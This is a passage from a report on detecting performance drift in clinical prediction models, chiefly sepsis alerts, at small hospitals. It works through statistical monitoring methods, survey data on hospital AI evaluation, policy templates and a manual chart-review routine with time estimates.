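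An update to the AI can also change which patients it flags, even when average performance improves. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of one product on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. But among 200 cancers that came to light between screenings, 23 moved into the highest category and 24 dropped out, so a hospital that looked only at the total would have seen it fall from 90 to 89.

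Running the old and new versions of a model on the same past cases is an efficient way to check an update, because any difference in results must come from the software. The Paragon Health Institute, a US policy organization, has proposed retesting AI devices regularly without using patients' outcomes, and less often if a device proves stable. Such retests could catch a bad update but not a change in a hospital's patients.

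Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors will talk with them about their wishes. During the pandemic, several causes together made the algorithm 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation. A routine check revealed the decline.

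*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on which causes matter most. It followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time, yet calibration worsened in all four. The decline was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. In the sepsis system, recent vital signs, laboratory results and some fields that clinicians fill in were increasingly missing when the software calculated a score. Four systems in one organization can't show how common each cause is elsewhere, and the association doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. But missing and late data usually have local causes, which matters when hospitals pool their results.

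A model's positive predictive value (PPV) can fall because the outcome it predicts has become rarer, even if the model itself has not got worse. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalization or death within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, the score's PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the share of veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2016 levels, the lower rate alone would have reduced the PPV to just under 15%, so most of the decline came from the rarer outcome.

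### A hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year

Suppose that a small hospital has 3,000 encounters a year and that 2% of them involve sepsis. That makes 60 cases and 2,940 encounters without sepsis. Its model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%, as the second version of Epic's model did at MetroHealth in Cleveland. In a typical year the model produces:

True alerts = 60 × 0.60 = 36

False alerts = 2,940 × 0.04 ≈ 118

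Total alerts ≈ 154

Now suppose that sensitivity falls to 45% and nothing else changes.

| In one year | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 36 | 27 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 24 | 33 |
| False alerts | 118 | 118 |
| Total alerts | 154 | 145 |
| PPV | 23% | 19% |

The staff would receive nine fewer alerts over the whole year, which nobody would notice. Even with a steady model, chance alone could move the yearly total between about 130 and 178. Following up every alert wouldn't help much either. If 36 of 154 alerts are correct, the 95% interval for the positive predictive value runs from 17% to 31%, which includes the new value of 19%.

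Measuring sensitivity directly means finding the missed cases as well, and the result is still uncertain. A standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true sensitivities that fit an observed share p among n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 60, the interval is (0.632 ± 0.128) ÷ 1.064, or 47% to 71%, so after a year of counting, the hospital can't tell whether its model catches half of all sepsis cases or seven in ten.

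The number of cases needed to detect a decline depends on how often the hospital is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The hospital then accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of overlooking a real fall of the chosen size. For a fall from 60% to 45%:

n = [1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40) + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

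n = (0.806 + 0.419)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 67 cases

At five cases a month, 67 cases take a little over 13 months. In that time the model would miss about 37 patients with sepsis, ten more than if it had not deteriorated. A smaller fall, to 50%, takes 151 cases to detect, or two and a half years.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the hospital knows its starting sensitivity was exactly 60%. If it also has to estimate the starting value from its own patients, it needs about 136 cases before the decline and another 136 after it, and each set takes more than two years to collect.

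Large systems don't have this problem. In the study by Wong and colleagues, MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year, so it would collect 67 in two weeks. The six Emory hospitals recorded 1,880 in two months and would need two to three days. Both would still have to wait for the outcomes, which took 3 to 14 days to appear in the records in the sepsis system that Kopanitsa studied.

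### Observed and expected cases

The simplest check on calibration compares the number of events that occurred with the number the model predicted. The hospital finds the predicted number by adding up the predicted risks of all its patients. For example, three patients with risks of 10%, 20% and 30% contribute 0.6 predicted events.

Observed-to-expected ratio = number of patients who had the event ÷ sum of all predicted risks

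A ratio of 1 means the model predicted the right total, and a ratio of 1.5 means there were 50% more cases than predicted. If the model predicts 60 cases and the small hospital observes 60, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.78 to 1.29. The true rate of sepsis could therefore be more than a quarter higher than the model predicts, and the hospital would not be able to tell.

This method needs a predicted probability and a known outcome for every patient, including those who set off no alert. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so the hospital would first have to estimate those probabilities from the same few cases.

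The ratio also misses errors that cancel out. A model that overestimates the risk of the sickest patients and underestimates everyone else's can still have a ratio of 1. The calibration slope can reveal this problem. It is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In Kopanitsa's sepsis system, the slope fell from 0.99 before deployment to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79 and then to 0.75, so a hospital that watched AUROC alone would have noticed the decline later.

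AUROC is a particularly poor warning sign when events are rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, in a setting where about 1% of patients died. When the pandemic changed the data, the trade-off between finding deaths and raising false alarms became far worse, but AUROC hardly moved for some models.

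Newer methods make calibration checks easier to run, but they still need enough events. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) sorts patients into risk groups and stores four running totals for each: observed events, expected events, the variance and the number of patients. Each new patient changes only one group's totals, so nobody has to go back to old records. In simulations with ten groups, the test detected predictions that were too extreme (a slope of 0.8) 99% of the time after 2,000 patients. The small hospital would see 2,000 patients in eight months, but only 40 of them would have sepsis. To follow drift, the user has to restart the totals each month or quarter, and one quarter gives the hospital only about 15 sepsis cases to spread over ten groups.

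*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a simulation study of bank loans, shows how much longer it takes to detect a failing model when there are fewer cases. The statistics are the same whether a model predicts sepsis or loan default. The study simulated risk models whose slope had fallen to 0.90. When the monitoring method detected the problem, it typically took 2 months with 50,000 loans, 4 months with 20,000, 13 months with 5,000 and 26 months with 2,000.

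### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots the same measure at regular intervals and draws limits around its usual value. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. For sensitivity, with n cases in each period, the usual limits are:

0.60 ± 3 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ n)

With 15 cases a quarter, the limits are 22% and 98%. The model could miss 11 of the 15 and still stay within them. With five cases a month, the lower limit is below zero, so the chart could not signal a problem even if the model missed every case.

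Control charts work better for common events. The hospital expects about 13 alerts a month, so the chart's upper limit is 13 + 3 × √13, or about 24. An increase like that of spring 2020, when the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%, would bring the count to about 30 and cross the limit in the first month. The hospital needs only a list of alerts to make this chart, but the chart will not reveal the nine that go missing when sensitivity falls.

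A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses rare cases more efficiently because it carries evidence forward instead of starting afresh each month. The hospital chooses the decline it wants to detect and then updates a running total S after each sepsis case:

New S = the larger of 0 and (old S + w)

If the model missed the case, w = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.40) = +0.32. If the model flagged it, w = ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60) = −0.29. Each weight compares the likelihood of the result at a sensitivity of 45% with its likelihood at 60%. Misses raise the running total, S, and flagged cases lower it toward zero. The hospital investigates when S reaches a limit set in advance.

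With a limit of 2, seven misses in a row are enough to trigger an investigation. By an approximate calculation, this chart would detect a fall to 45% after about 30 cases on average, or six months, and would produce a false alarm about every two and a half years. Raising the limit to 3 would extend the time between false alarms to about nine years, but detection would take more than ten months on average. To detect a failure faster without more false alarms, the hospital would need more cases.

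CUSUM requires a record of every sepsis case in order, with a note of whether the model flagged it. Its main weakness is that it can't include missed cases that nobody finds. If clinicians look for sepsis mostly in patients who set off an alert, the patients the model misses may never be counted, and the chart will look reassuring. A CUSUM for sensitivity also doesn't track false alerts, which require a separate chart.

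### Checking the inputs without waiting for outcomes

Every encounter provides input data, while only one in 50 provides a sepsis case. A hospital can therefore detect a change in its inputs much sooner than a change in accuracy. Kolla and colleagues used the standardized mean difference, which for each input is:

(average now − average before) ÷ standard deviation

They treated a difference of 0.1 or more as notable. If the small hospital compares one quarter (750 encounters) with the year before (3,000), the margin of error is about 0.08, so it could just about detect a shift of that size. But Epic's sepsis model has 66 inputs, so about three would exceed the margin each quarter by chance, and someone would have to investigate each one.

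Subasri and colleagues avoided testing each input separately by comparing the model's outputs. They ran the model on earlier patients and on recent ones, and then measured how different the two sets of results were with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among earlier patients + average similarity among recent patients − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

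The result is close to zero when the groups look alike. The method worked best with 1,000 recent encounters, which the small hospital would collect in four months. But the researchers set up their detector with 10,000 earlier patients, which would take this hospital more than three years to collect.

Counting missing data is more practical. Suppose 10% of encounters normally lack a blood count when the model calculates its score, and a change at the laboratory doubles this to 20%. With 250 encounters a month, the upper control limit is 10% + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 250), or 15.7%, so the hospital would probably notice the change in the first month. The hospital needs a log of which inputs the model received, so someone must be able to extract it or persuade the EHR vendor to supply it.

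None of these comparisons shows whether patients are worse off. Inputs can shift harmlessly, as with the troponin test in Toronto. The link between signs and disease can also change while the inputs stay the same, and the comparisons can't detect that. When a model's performance does decline, a shifted input may not be the cause. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the veterans' score without the inputs that had shifted or carried the most weight, the drift did not shrink.

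Another shortcut is to track an outcome that arrives earlier than the one that matters. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts survival at 30 days, whose users could check it against survival at 5 days. For sepsis in a small hospital, this saves at most a couple of weeks, while collecting enough cases takes more than a year.

Auditing also takes staff time. According to Scientific American, a Stanford team spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for fairness and reliability. A small hospital would have less data, but writing the queries and agreeing on a definition of sepsis would take about as much work.

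### When a useful alert looks false

Most of these methods compare predictions with what happened to patients, but an alert is meant to change what happens. Suppose an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, and early antibiotics stop an infection before it damages the organs. The patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, so the record shows an alert without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm.

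Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon raised this problem in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025). In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), Ansari, Baur and Admon show how large the effect can be. Using real data on a model that predicts patient deterioration, they simulated treatment by relabeling some flagged but untreated patients as treated, then removing the bad outcome from some of those who had had one. As the simulated treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than chance, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

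The small hospital could be misled in the same way. Suppose, generously, that treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 36 patients whom the model correctly flags. The hospital records 42 cases instead of 60, and the model flagged 18 of them. Measured sensitivity is 18 ÷ 42, or 43%, and PPV is 18 ÷ 154, or 12%. The sensitivity looks worse than the decline to 45% in the earlier example, even though the alert has saved 18 people from sepsis. Switching the model off because of these figures would harm patients.

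Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Common definitions of sepsis require an order for cultures and antibiotics. A false alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and a patient who has organ trouble for some other reason will then count as a sepsis case. The effect is more dangerous when clinicians treat a patient less actively because a model predicts a poor outcome. If the patient then dies, the prediction appears correct. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn that a model can be both accurate and harmful for this reason.

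It is unclear how much this distorts sepsis monitoring in practice. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the second version of Epic's model went live. That suggests the alerts neither prevented nor created many cases, though the two effects could have offset each other.

### Silent periods, withheld alerts and causal adjustment

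Running the model in silent mode removes the problem, because an alert that nobody sees can't change treatment. This is easy to justify before launch, since clinicians have never had the alerts and no patient loses anything. After launch it means taking the alerts away, and the small hospital would have to do that for 13 months to collect 67 cases. A single silent month would be easier to accept but would yield only five cases.

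The hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random selection of patients and measure accuracy in that group. If it withheld them for one patient in ten, it would collect six usable cases a year and need 11 years to reach 67. If it withheld them for half, it would need more than two years. Whatever the proportion, a model with 60% sensitivity would correctly flag about 40 of those 67 patients, but their clinicians would not receive the alerts.

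Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts may put patients at risk once staff have come to rely on a tool. This objection is arguably weaker for sepsis alerts, because the evidence that they help patients is mixed, and MetroHealth silenced them for half of the patients in a trial. But a trial has a research team, ethical review and an end date, while monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use. A hospital without informatics staff would also struggle to set up the randomization. At a site this small, withholding alerts would put patients at considerable risk while producing very little information about the model.

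Tracking patients' outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrust the alert or have no effective treatment, and may improve for reasons unrelated to the model. The small hospital would also have too few deaths to show whether the model is failing. At MetroHealth, 9% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital, and at that rate the small hospital would have five or six sepsis deaths a year.

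Causal adjustment leaves the alerts on and tries to calculate what would have happened without them. Ansari and colleagues first estimate the model's effect on how often the bad outcome occurs:

Effect of model = (effect of treatment × share treated) after launch − (effect of treatment × share treated) before launch

Here the effect of treatment is the change in risk among the patients who received it. The effect of the model is negative if it prevents bad outcomes. They then use it to correct the measured results:

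Corrected sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients who had the outcome without an alert) ÷ (share who had the outcome − effect of model)

Corrected PPV = measured PPV − effect of model ÷ share of patients with an alert

In the example, 42 of 3,000 patients (1.4%) had sepsis, including 24 (0.8%) who had no alert. The model prevented another 18 cases (an effect of −0.6%), so 2.0% of patients would have had sepsis without it. Corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 2.0, or 60%, which matches the model's true sensitivity.

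The hospital would struggle to know that the model prevented 18 cases. If it estimated 9, the formula would give a sensitivity of 53%, and if it estimated 27, 65%. To estimate the effect of treatment, the hospital has to account for everything that influenced both who got treated and who became ill, and no test can confirm that it has done so. Ansari and colleagues recovered the correct values in simulations with a million patients. Their method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the method does not yet cover it.

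Their work does offer a measure that a small hospital can use, the number of missed cases. If the model affects care only through its alerts, it can't have changed what happened to patients who had no alert, so this count is free of the distortion. In the example, it rises from 24 to 33 a year when sensitivity falls to 45%. But chance alone could produce anything from about 15 to 34 in a year, so the count reveals the decline no faster than the other measures.

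### Pooling cases across hospitals

If ten hospitals of this size combined their data, they would have 600 sepsis cases a year and reach 67 in about six weeks. Pooling is the only one of these remedies that directly increases the number of cases. It works best for a failure that affects every hospital at once, such as a bad software update, because every hospital's cases then provide evidence of the same failure.

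Pooling can also hide a failure at one site. Suppose sensitivity stays at 60% in nine of the hospitals but drops to 30% in the tenth, perhaps because its laboratory results now reach the software too late. The model then misses 42 of the tenth hospital's 60 patients with sepsis. The pooled sensitivity is 57%, and with 600 cases the 95% interval is about 53% to 61%. Because that interval still includes 60%, the group does not detect the problem.

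Testing each hospital in the pool separately brings back the problem of small samples, since each still has only 60 cases. It also produces more false alarms. If each of ten hospitals has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%.

A compromise is partial pooling, which mixes a hospital's own result with the group's:

Estimate = w × own sensitivity + (1 − w) × group sensitivity, where w = n ÷ (n + k)

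The hospital's own result counts for more when it has many cases (n). The group has less influence when hospitals differ more from one another, because the constant k is then smaller. If true sensitivities typically vary by about 5 percentage points around a group average of 60%, k is about 95, and a hospital whose model flagged 27 of its 60 cases (45%) would get an estimate of 54%. If they vary by about 10 points, k is about 23 and the estimate is 49%. Pulling results toward the group average reduces the effect of an unlucky year, but it also makes a real failure look closer to normal.

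The similarity of the hospitals therefore matters a great deal, and size alone is a weak guide to it. Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals in Toronto transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that in the early months of COVID-19, the share of patients with sepsis alerts generally rose at large hospitals but changed in more varied ways at small ones, so an average across the small hospitals would have described few of them well.

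Wong and colleagues found that health systems need very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases. Hospitals that pool their results therefore need to record each site's threshold, software version and definition of sepsis. Otherwise, a change in the total may only mean that one hospital changed a setting.

Kopanitsa's results suggest another limit of pooled accuracy. If missing and late data cause much of the decline, many failures will begin at a single hospital, and pooled accuracy is least likely to reveal those. A monthly count of missing inputs at that hospital could signal a possible failure within weeks, but someone there would still have to check whether the model was missing patients.

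## What small hospitals check now and what their own staff can check

Most of what researchers know about what US hospitals check comes from one survey. Every year the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body, sends each hospital's chief executive a questionnaire on information technology and asks that whoever knows the hospital's systems best fill it in. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the 2024 answers for the federal government. Hospitals with predictive models in their electronic health record (EHR) reported what share of those models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

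Among these users, 82% had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 74% for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms in one group of patients than in another. After launch, 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring. Fewer hospitals had done this work for all or most of their models: 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for evaluation or monitoring after launch. The results differed widely by type of hospital.

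| 2024 | Independent | In a system | Critical access | Not critical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI in the EHR | 37% | 86% | 50% | 80% |
| Users that evaluated accuracy | 41% | 76% | 59% | 74% |
| Users that evaluated bias | 31% | 62% | 47% | 60% |
| Users that monitored after launch | 38% | 62% | 47% | 61% |

The last three rows appear to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, because they fit the national totals for that group, not the higher totals. Affiliation makes a bigger difference than critical access status, probably because many critical access hospitals belong to a system that does the checking for them.

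Multiplying the rows shows that about 14% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI and monitored most of it, while 23% used it but didn't report monitoring most of it. The second figure is higher for system members, at 33%, because many more of them use models.

Independent hospitals also show no sign of catching up. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share that evaluated its accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024 for hospitals in systems, but fell from 44% to 41% for independent hospitals. The small fall could be chance, because only about 170 of the independent hospitals that responded used predictive AI. Critical access hospitals stayed at 59%.

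### Why published figures differ

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2023 survey. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites its finding that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated accuracy locally and 44% evaluated bias. These figures are compatible with the 82% in the federal brief, which also includes hospitals that had evaluated only a few of their models. Chang and colleagues report that in 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated all or most of them for accuracy and 44% did so for bias. Nong's team probably used the same measure but included slightly different hospitals. By the brief's looser measure, the share hardly changed between the two years (80% and 82%).

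*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 answers but also included hospitals whose models run outside the EHR. In this wider group, 33% did none of the three checks for most of their models. The study also compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that did all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than hospitals that did only one. Everson, Nong and Richwine conclude that a hospital's EHR vendor and finances may drive adoption more than its ability to test the tools.

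The 2024 answers are the latest national figures on evaluation. Richwine and colleagues, who analyzed the 2025 survey, reported which tools hospitals used and who made them, but nothing about testing. Their figure of 69% for predictive AI does not show a fall from the 71% that Chang and colleagues found for 2024, because the two teams counted differently. Chang's team counted only models in the EHR and left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine's team counted all models and treated "don't know" as not using AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) still asks about AI in its newest questionnaire.

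### What the survey answers leave open

Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, based on size, ownership, region and similar characteristics. This can't correct for other differences between hospitals that match on those characteristics, such as two small rural hospitals. A hospital with nobody to oversee its models may also have nobody to fill in a long form about them, in which case the true rates of checking are lower than the survey suggests.

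Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%), or had monitored them (18%). On accuracy, 82% said they had evaluated some models, so only about 3% said they had evaluated none. If a hospital belongs to a system, headquarters may have tested the model without telling the local staff. In an independent hospital, if the best-informed person doesn't know of a test, probably nobody is using its results.

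The wording also lets a 25-bed hospital truthfully report an evaluation if its health system tested the model on pooled data, even if nobody looked at that hospital's patients separately. Some health systems may also have given one answer for all their hospitals. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported evaluating models for accuracy, 83% for bias, and 81% reported monitoring them. In 2023, the figures for accuracy and bias were both 85%. Other types of hospital reported evaluating bias much less often than accuracy, so the matching figures suggest a few large chains answered identically for many sites.

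The biggest gap in the survey data is the quality of the checks. The questionnaire gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, but it set no minimum number of patients and had no questions about the test's date or results. A manager who looked at 20 alerts and a team that analyzed 30,000 encounters could both answer "all models". The answers also combine sepsis alerts with models that predict missed appointments or simplify billing. Even a careful test of a sepsis model may reveal little in a hospital with few sepsis cases.

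Published research on rural hospitals does little to fill this gap. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found 26 studies published between 2010 and April 2025, 14 of them on predictive models. Of those 14, only four reached deployment, none predicted sepsis, and only one tested a model on patients from a different place. The review found no studies of generative AI in a rural setting. Nong's team suggested that cost may be one reason hospitals test so little themselves, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

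### North Country Hospital and the policy templates

North Country Hospital, the critical access hospital in Vermont mentioned earlier, shows how a small hospital can organize its oversight. It is almost two hours from the nearest large referral hospital. In early 2025, when it was considering an AI scribe, its physicians asked whether patients had to consent. The ethics committee recommended requiring consent and setting up a permanent group to review AI.

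Batchelder and Dale describe the process that followed. Anyone who wants a new tool fills in a request form that covers the expected benefits and risks, the data involved, cost and human oversight. The form also names a business owner, who will answer for the tool. The vendor completes a questionnaire about validation, bias testing, maintenance and drift prevention. The committee then recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral, with a written summary. Administrative tools that don't affect patient care can take a faster route.

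Approved tools need defined performance measures, a way to report incidents, a yearly re-evaluation and a review after each major upgrade. The business owner reports the results to the committee. This gives the hospital a regular opportunity to check whether a tool still works, which many hospitals lack.

But the account, which a consultant co-wrote, gives no performance figures. It shows that a small hospital can set up such a process, but not that the process has detected a failing model. The committee also includes someone from clinical informatics, so North Country has more expertise than a hospital with no informatics staff. North Country plans to switch to Epic in spring 2027 and expects the switch to bring many more AI features.

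Other small hospitals can start from a template. The *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) comes from the Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organization, with funding from the state hospital association's nonprofit arm. It calls for a register of every AI tool, including models inside the EHR, and puts sepsis models in the highest of three risk tiers. Twice a year, clinical leaders should review how many alerts staff receive and how staff respond. The chief medical officer should also look for alerts that clinicians often override, and can suspend a tool immediately if its performance declines or it endangers patients.

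KHI recognizes that many critical access hospitals can't afford their own validation studies. It advises them to ask vendors whether they have tested the tool on similar patients, and to write down the answer even if it is no. This is useful before a purchase, but it doesn't show whether the model works afterward. The template's section on predictive alerts covers only alerts that appeared, so a hospital could follow it exactly and never look for the patients with sepsis who set off no alert.

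The guide estimates the time needed to write the policy but not to do the checks. Its estimates add up to 7.5 to 11 hours for one person to work through the core sections, not counting meetings and approvals. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, which Microsoft sponsored, advises rural hospitals to require annual revalidation of all AI tools, although it also says that many of these hospitals lack the patients and expertise to maintain models. A hospital that accepts this advice still has to decide who will open which records, and how often.

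### A routine that needs no programmer

A quality nurse, a medical records clerk and a manager could check a sepsis model by hand. The rough estimates here are for the earlier example of a hospital with 3,000 encounters and 60 sepsis cases a year. Its model flags 36 of those cases, misses 24 and sends about 154 alerts in all, counting one per stay.

**The manager keeps a list of active models** that records each one's vendor, version, alert threshold, owner, last upgrade date and shutdown steps. The EHR vendor can supply a first list, and department heads can add the tools they use. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of critical access hospitals with predictive AI had at least one model from their EHR vendor, so one request to that vendor should cover much of the list. Setting up the list takes a few days, and updating it every quarter takes about 8 hours a year.

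**Alert review.** The nurse opens the chart of each patient who set off an alert and checks whether the patient had sepsis or an infection that could have led to it, whether a clinician had already ordered cultures or antibiotics when the alert appeared, and what the staff did next. At 10 minutes per chart, reviewing a year's 154 alerts takes about 26 hours.

The second question identifies alerts that came too late to help. The third identifies useful alerts that would otherwise count as false because a doctor responded and treated the infection before it became sepsis. The nurse can't be sure what would have happened without the alert, but her record is more informative than a simple count.

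If there are too many alerts to review, checking a sample is enough. Reviewing every second alert halves the work, and the 95% interval for PPV only widens from 17–31% to about 15–34%. Sampling becomes necessary when the alert threshold is low. At a threshold that flagged 21% of encounters, as at Mass General Brigham, this hospital would flag 630 patients a year, and reviewing them all would take 105 hours.

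**Searching for missed cases.** A targeted search finds missed cases better than reading random charts. Each month, the records clerk lists patients who had a discharge code for sepsis, died, or were transferred to a larger hospital, and the laboratory adds patients with bacteria in their blood cultures. Random reading works poorly because missed cases are rare. The 24 missed cases are among 2,846 encounters without an alert, so 100 random charts from that group would contain fewer than one missed case on average, with a 43% chance of containing none.

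If this produces 120 charts a year and each takes 20 minutes, the search takes 40 hours. The nurse should look at the alert history only after deciding whether the patient had sepsis, because knowing that the model gave no alert could influence her judgment. For each confirmed case, she then notes whether and when an alert appeared. If the record system doesn't show past alerts to ordinary users, the hospital has to ask the vendor for a report.

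Transferred patients need particular attention because a small hospital sends many of its sickest patients elsewhere, and the receiving hospital may be the first to diagnose sepsis. The small hospital won't learn that its model missed the case unless the receiving hospital calls or writes.

**Staff can keep a log of complaints and overrides.** They need a simple way to report a strange score, a confusing alert or a patient the model should have flagged. The manager reads the entries and the most common reasons for dismissing alerts once a month, which takes about 12 hours a year. Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean the model is wrong. KHI notes that vendors often base alerts on the response times of larger hospitals with more staff, so two nurses on a night shift may be dismissing correct alerts because they can't get to every patient. The log also depends on clinicians noticing errors,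 which they often fail to do.

**Checks after each upgrade.** The manager reads the release notes and confirms that the threshold has not changed. The nurse then opens 20 current patients' records and checks that each has a recent score. If the screen shows the model's inputs, the nurse also checks that the latest vital signs and blood count have reached the model. Some vendors may also run the model in the training copy of the record system, where staff can enter a dozen invented patients before and after the upgrade and compare their scores. Checking four upgrades a year at 4 hours each takes 16 hours.

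Staff can count alerts afterward to tell whether the model has stopped working. At 154 alerts a year, a working model would go a whole week without an alert about eight times a year, but two weeks only about once every two or three years. Two weeks without an alert is therefore a good reason to call the vendor. A drop by half in the number of alerts would take two or three months to become clear.

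**Write down when to switch the model off.** The hospital should agree on the rule before a problem occurs, because staff who have come to rely on an alert will find reasons to keep it. KHI says who can suspend a tool but does not suggest figures. For this hospital, the rule could be:

- If a score belongs to the wrong patient or uses another patient's data, suspend the model immediately.
- If there are no alerts for two weeks, tell staff not to rely on the model and call the vendor.
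- If there are more than 24 alerts in a month, review the threshold and recent changes.
- If the model misses seven confirmed sepsis cases in a row, suspend it until someone finds the cause. With a sensitivity of 60%, there is only a 0.2% chance that any given seven cases would all be missed.
- If two missed cases in one quarter have the same technical cause, suspend the model unless the vendor can fix it within an agreed time.

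The rule should also name a person for nights and weekends and specify a replacement for the alert, such as a bedside score that nurses calculate on each shift. A hospital without informatics staff may be unable to turn the software off itself, so it should find out in advance whom to call at the vendor and how long the change takes. A quarterly meeting of three people to apply the rule adds 12 hours a year.

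AI scribes need a different check because they send no alerts. Each clinician can compare two notes a month with their own memory of the visit, preferably on the same day, and record what the software left out or made up. For ten clinicians at 5 minutes a note, this takes 20 hours a year in total. KHI warns that scribes may be less accurate with regional dialects or poor audio, so the sample should include such visits, as well as visits from the first days after an update.

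### What 114 hours can find

| Task for the sepsis model | Hours a year | Failures it can find | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | 8 | Unknown models and outdated versions | Poor accuracy |
| Alert review | 26 | Late or unhelpful alerts | Patients with no alert |
| Search for missed cases | 40 | Missed cases that someone later recognized | Cases that nobody recognized |
| Log of complaints and overrides | 12 | Too many alerts, strange scores | Errors that look normal |
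| Upgrade checks | 16 | Stopped alerts, changed settings, missing data | Small changes in accuracy |
| Quarterly meeting | 12 | Problems that nobody has acted on | Anything the staff did not record |

The total is 114 hours a year, a little over two hours a week or about 5% of a full-time job. A second model of the same kind would add about 82 hours, because the list, the log and the meeting can cover both. Four such models would take 360 hours, or 17% of a full-time job, which may be too much for a 25-bed hospital. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI in 2025 applied it to nine of 16 listed purposes on average. The hospital would have to choose which models to check closely, and should probably start with those whose missed alerts could delay treatment.

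The routine works best for sudden, obvious failures. Within days or weeks, it should catch a model that stops running, an upgrade that resets the threshold or a flood of new alerts. It is much worse at detecting a gradual decline, because reading the charts carefully can't make up for having so few sepsis cases.

One advantage of reading charts over running a statistical test is that a nurse can often see why the model missed a case. Suppose the model misses six patients in a quarter, which is normal for this hospital, and the nurse finds that four of them had no blood count in the system until hours after it was drawn. She has found a fault that the hospital may be able to fix and that the total would not have revealed. Kopanitsa's results suggest that this type of fault may be common.

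The routine can't detect a problem that affects only a small group of patients. If 5% of the hospital's patients speak little English, that group would have about three sepsis cases a year, too few to show that the model works badly for them. The routine also misses patients who went home alive without the model or the clinicians noticing their sepsis. Some of them may return within days, so the nurse could add readmissions for infection to her search, though she would then have more charts to review.

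No published evidence shows that a small hospital has run the whole routine for several years. The routine depends heavily on one nurse and may be the first task dropped when the wards are short of staff. KHI recommends naming a backup for every critical role, but a hospital may still find it hard to keep two hours a week free for checks that usually reveal no problems.

### The option of leaving a model off

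If a hospital can't spare these hours, it can decide not to use the model. Staff then won't get false alerts or be wrongly reassured when no alert appears, but they may recognize some patients later than the model would have flagged them.

If the rate found in the 2021 Michigan test roughly holds at this hospital, the model would flag about four septic patients a year who had not received timely antibiotics. Without the alert, they might wait longer for treatment, but staff would avoid about 118 false alerts a year and save most of the review time.

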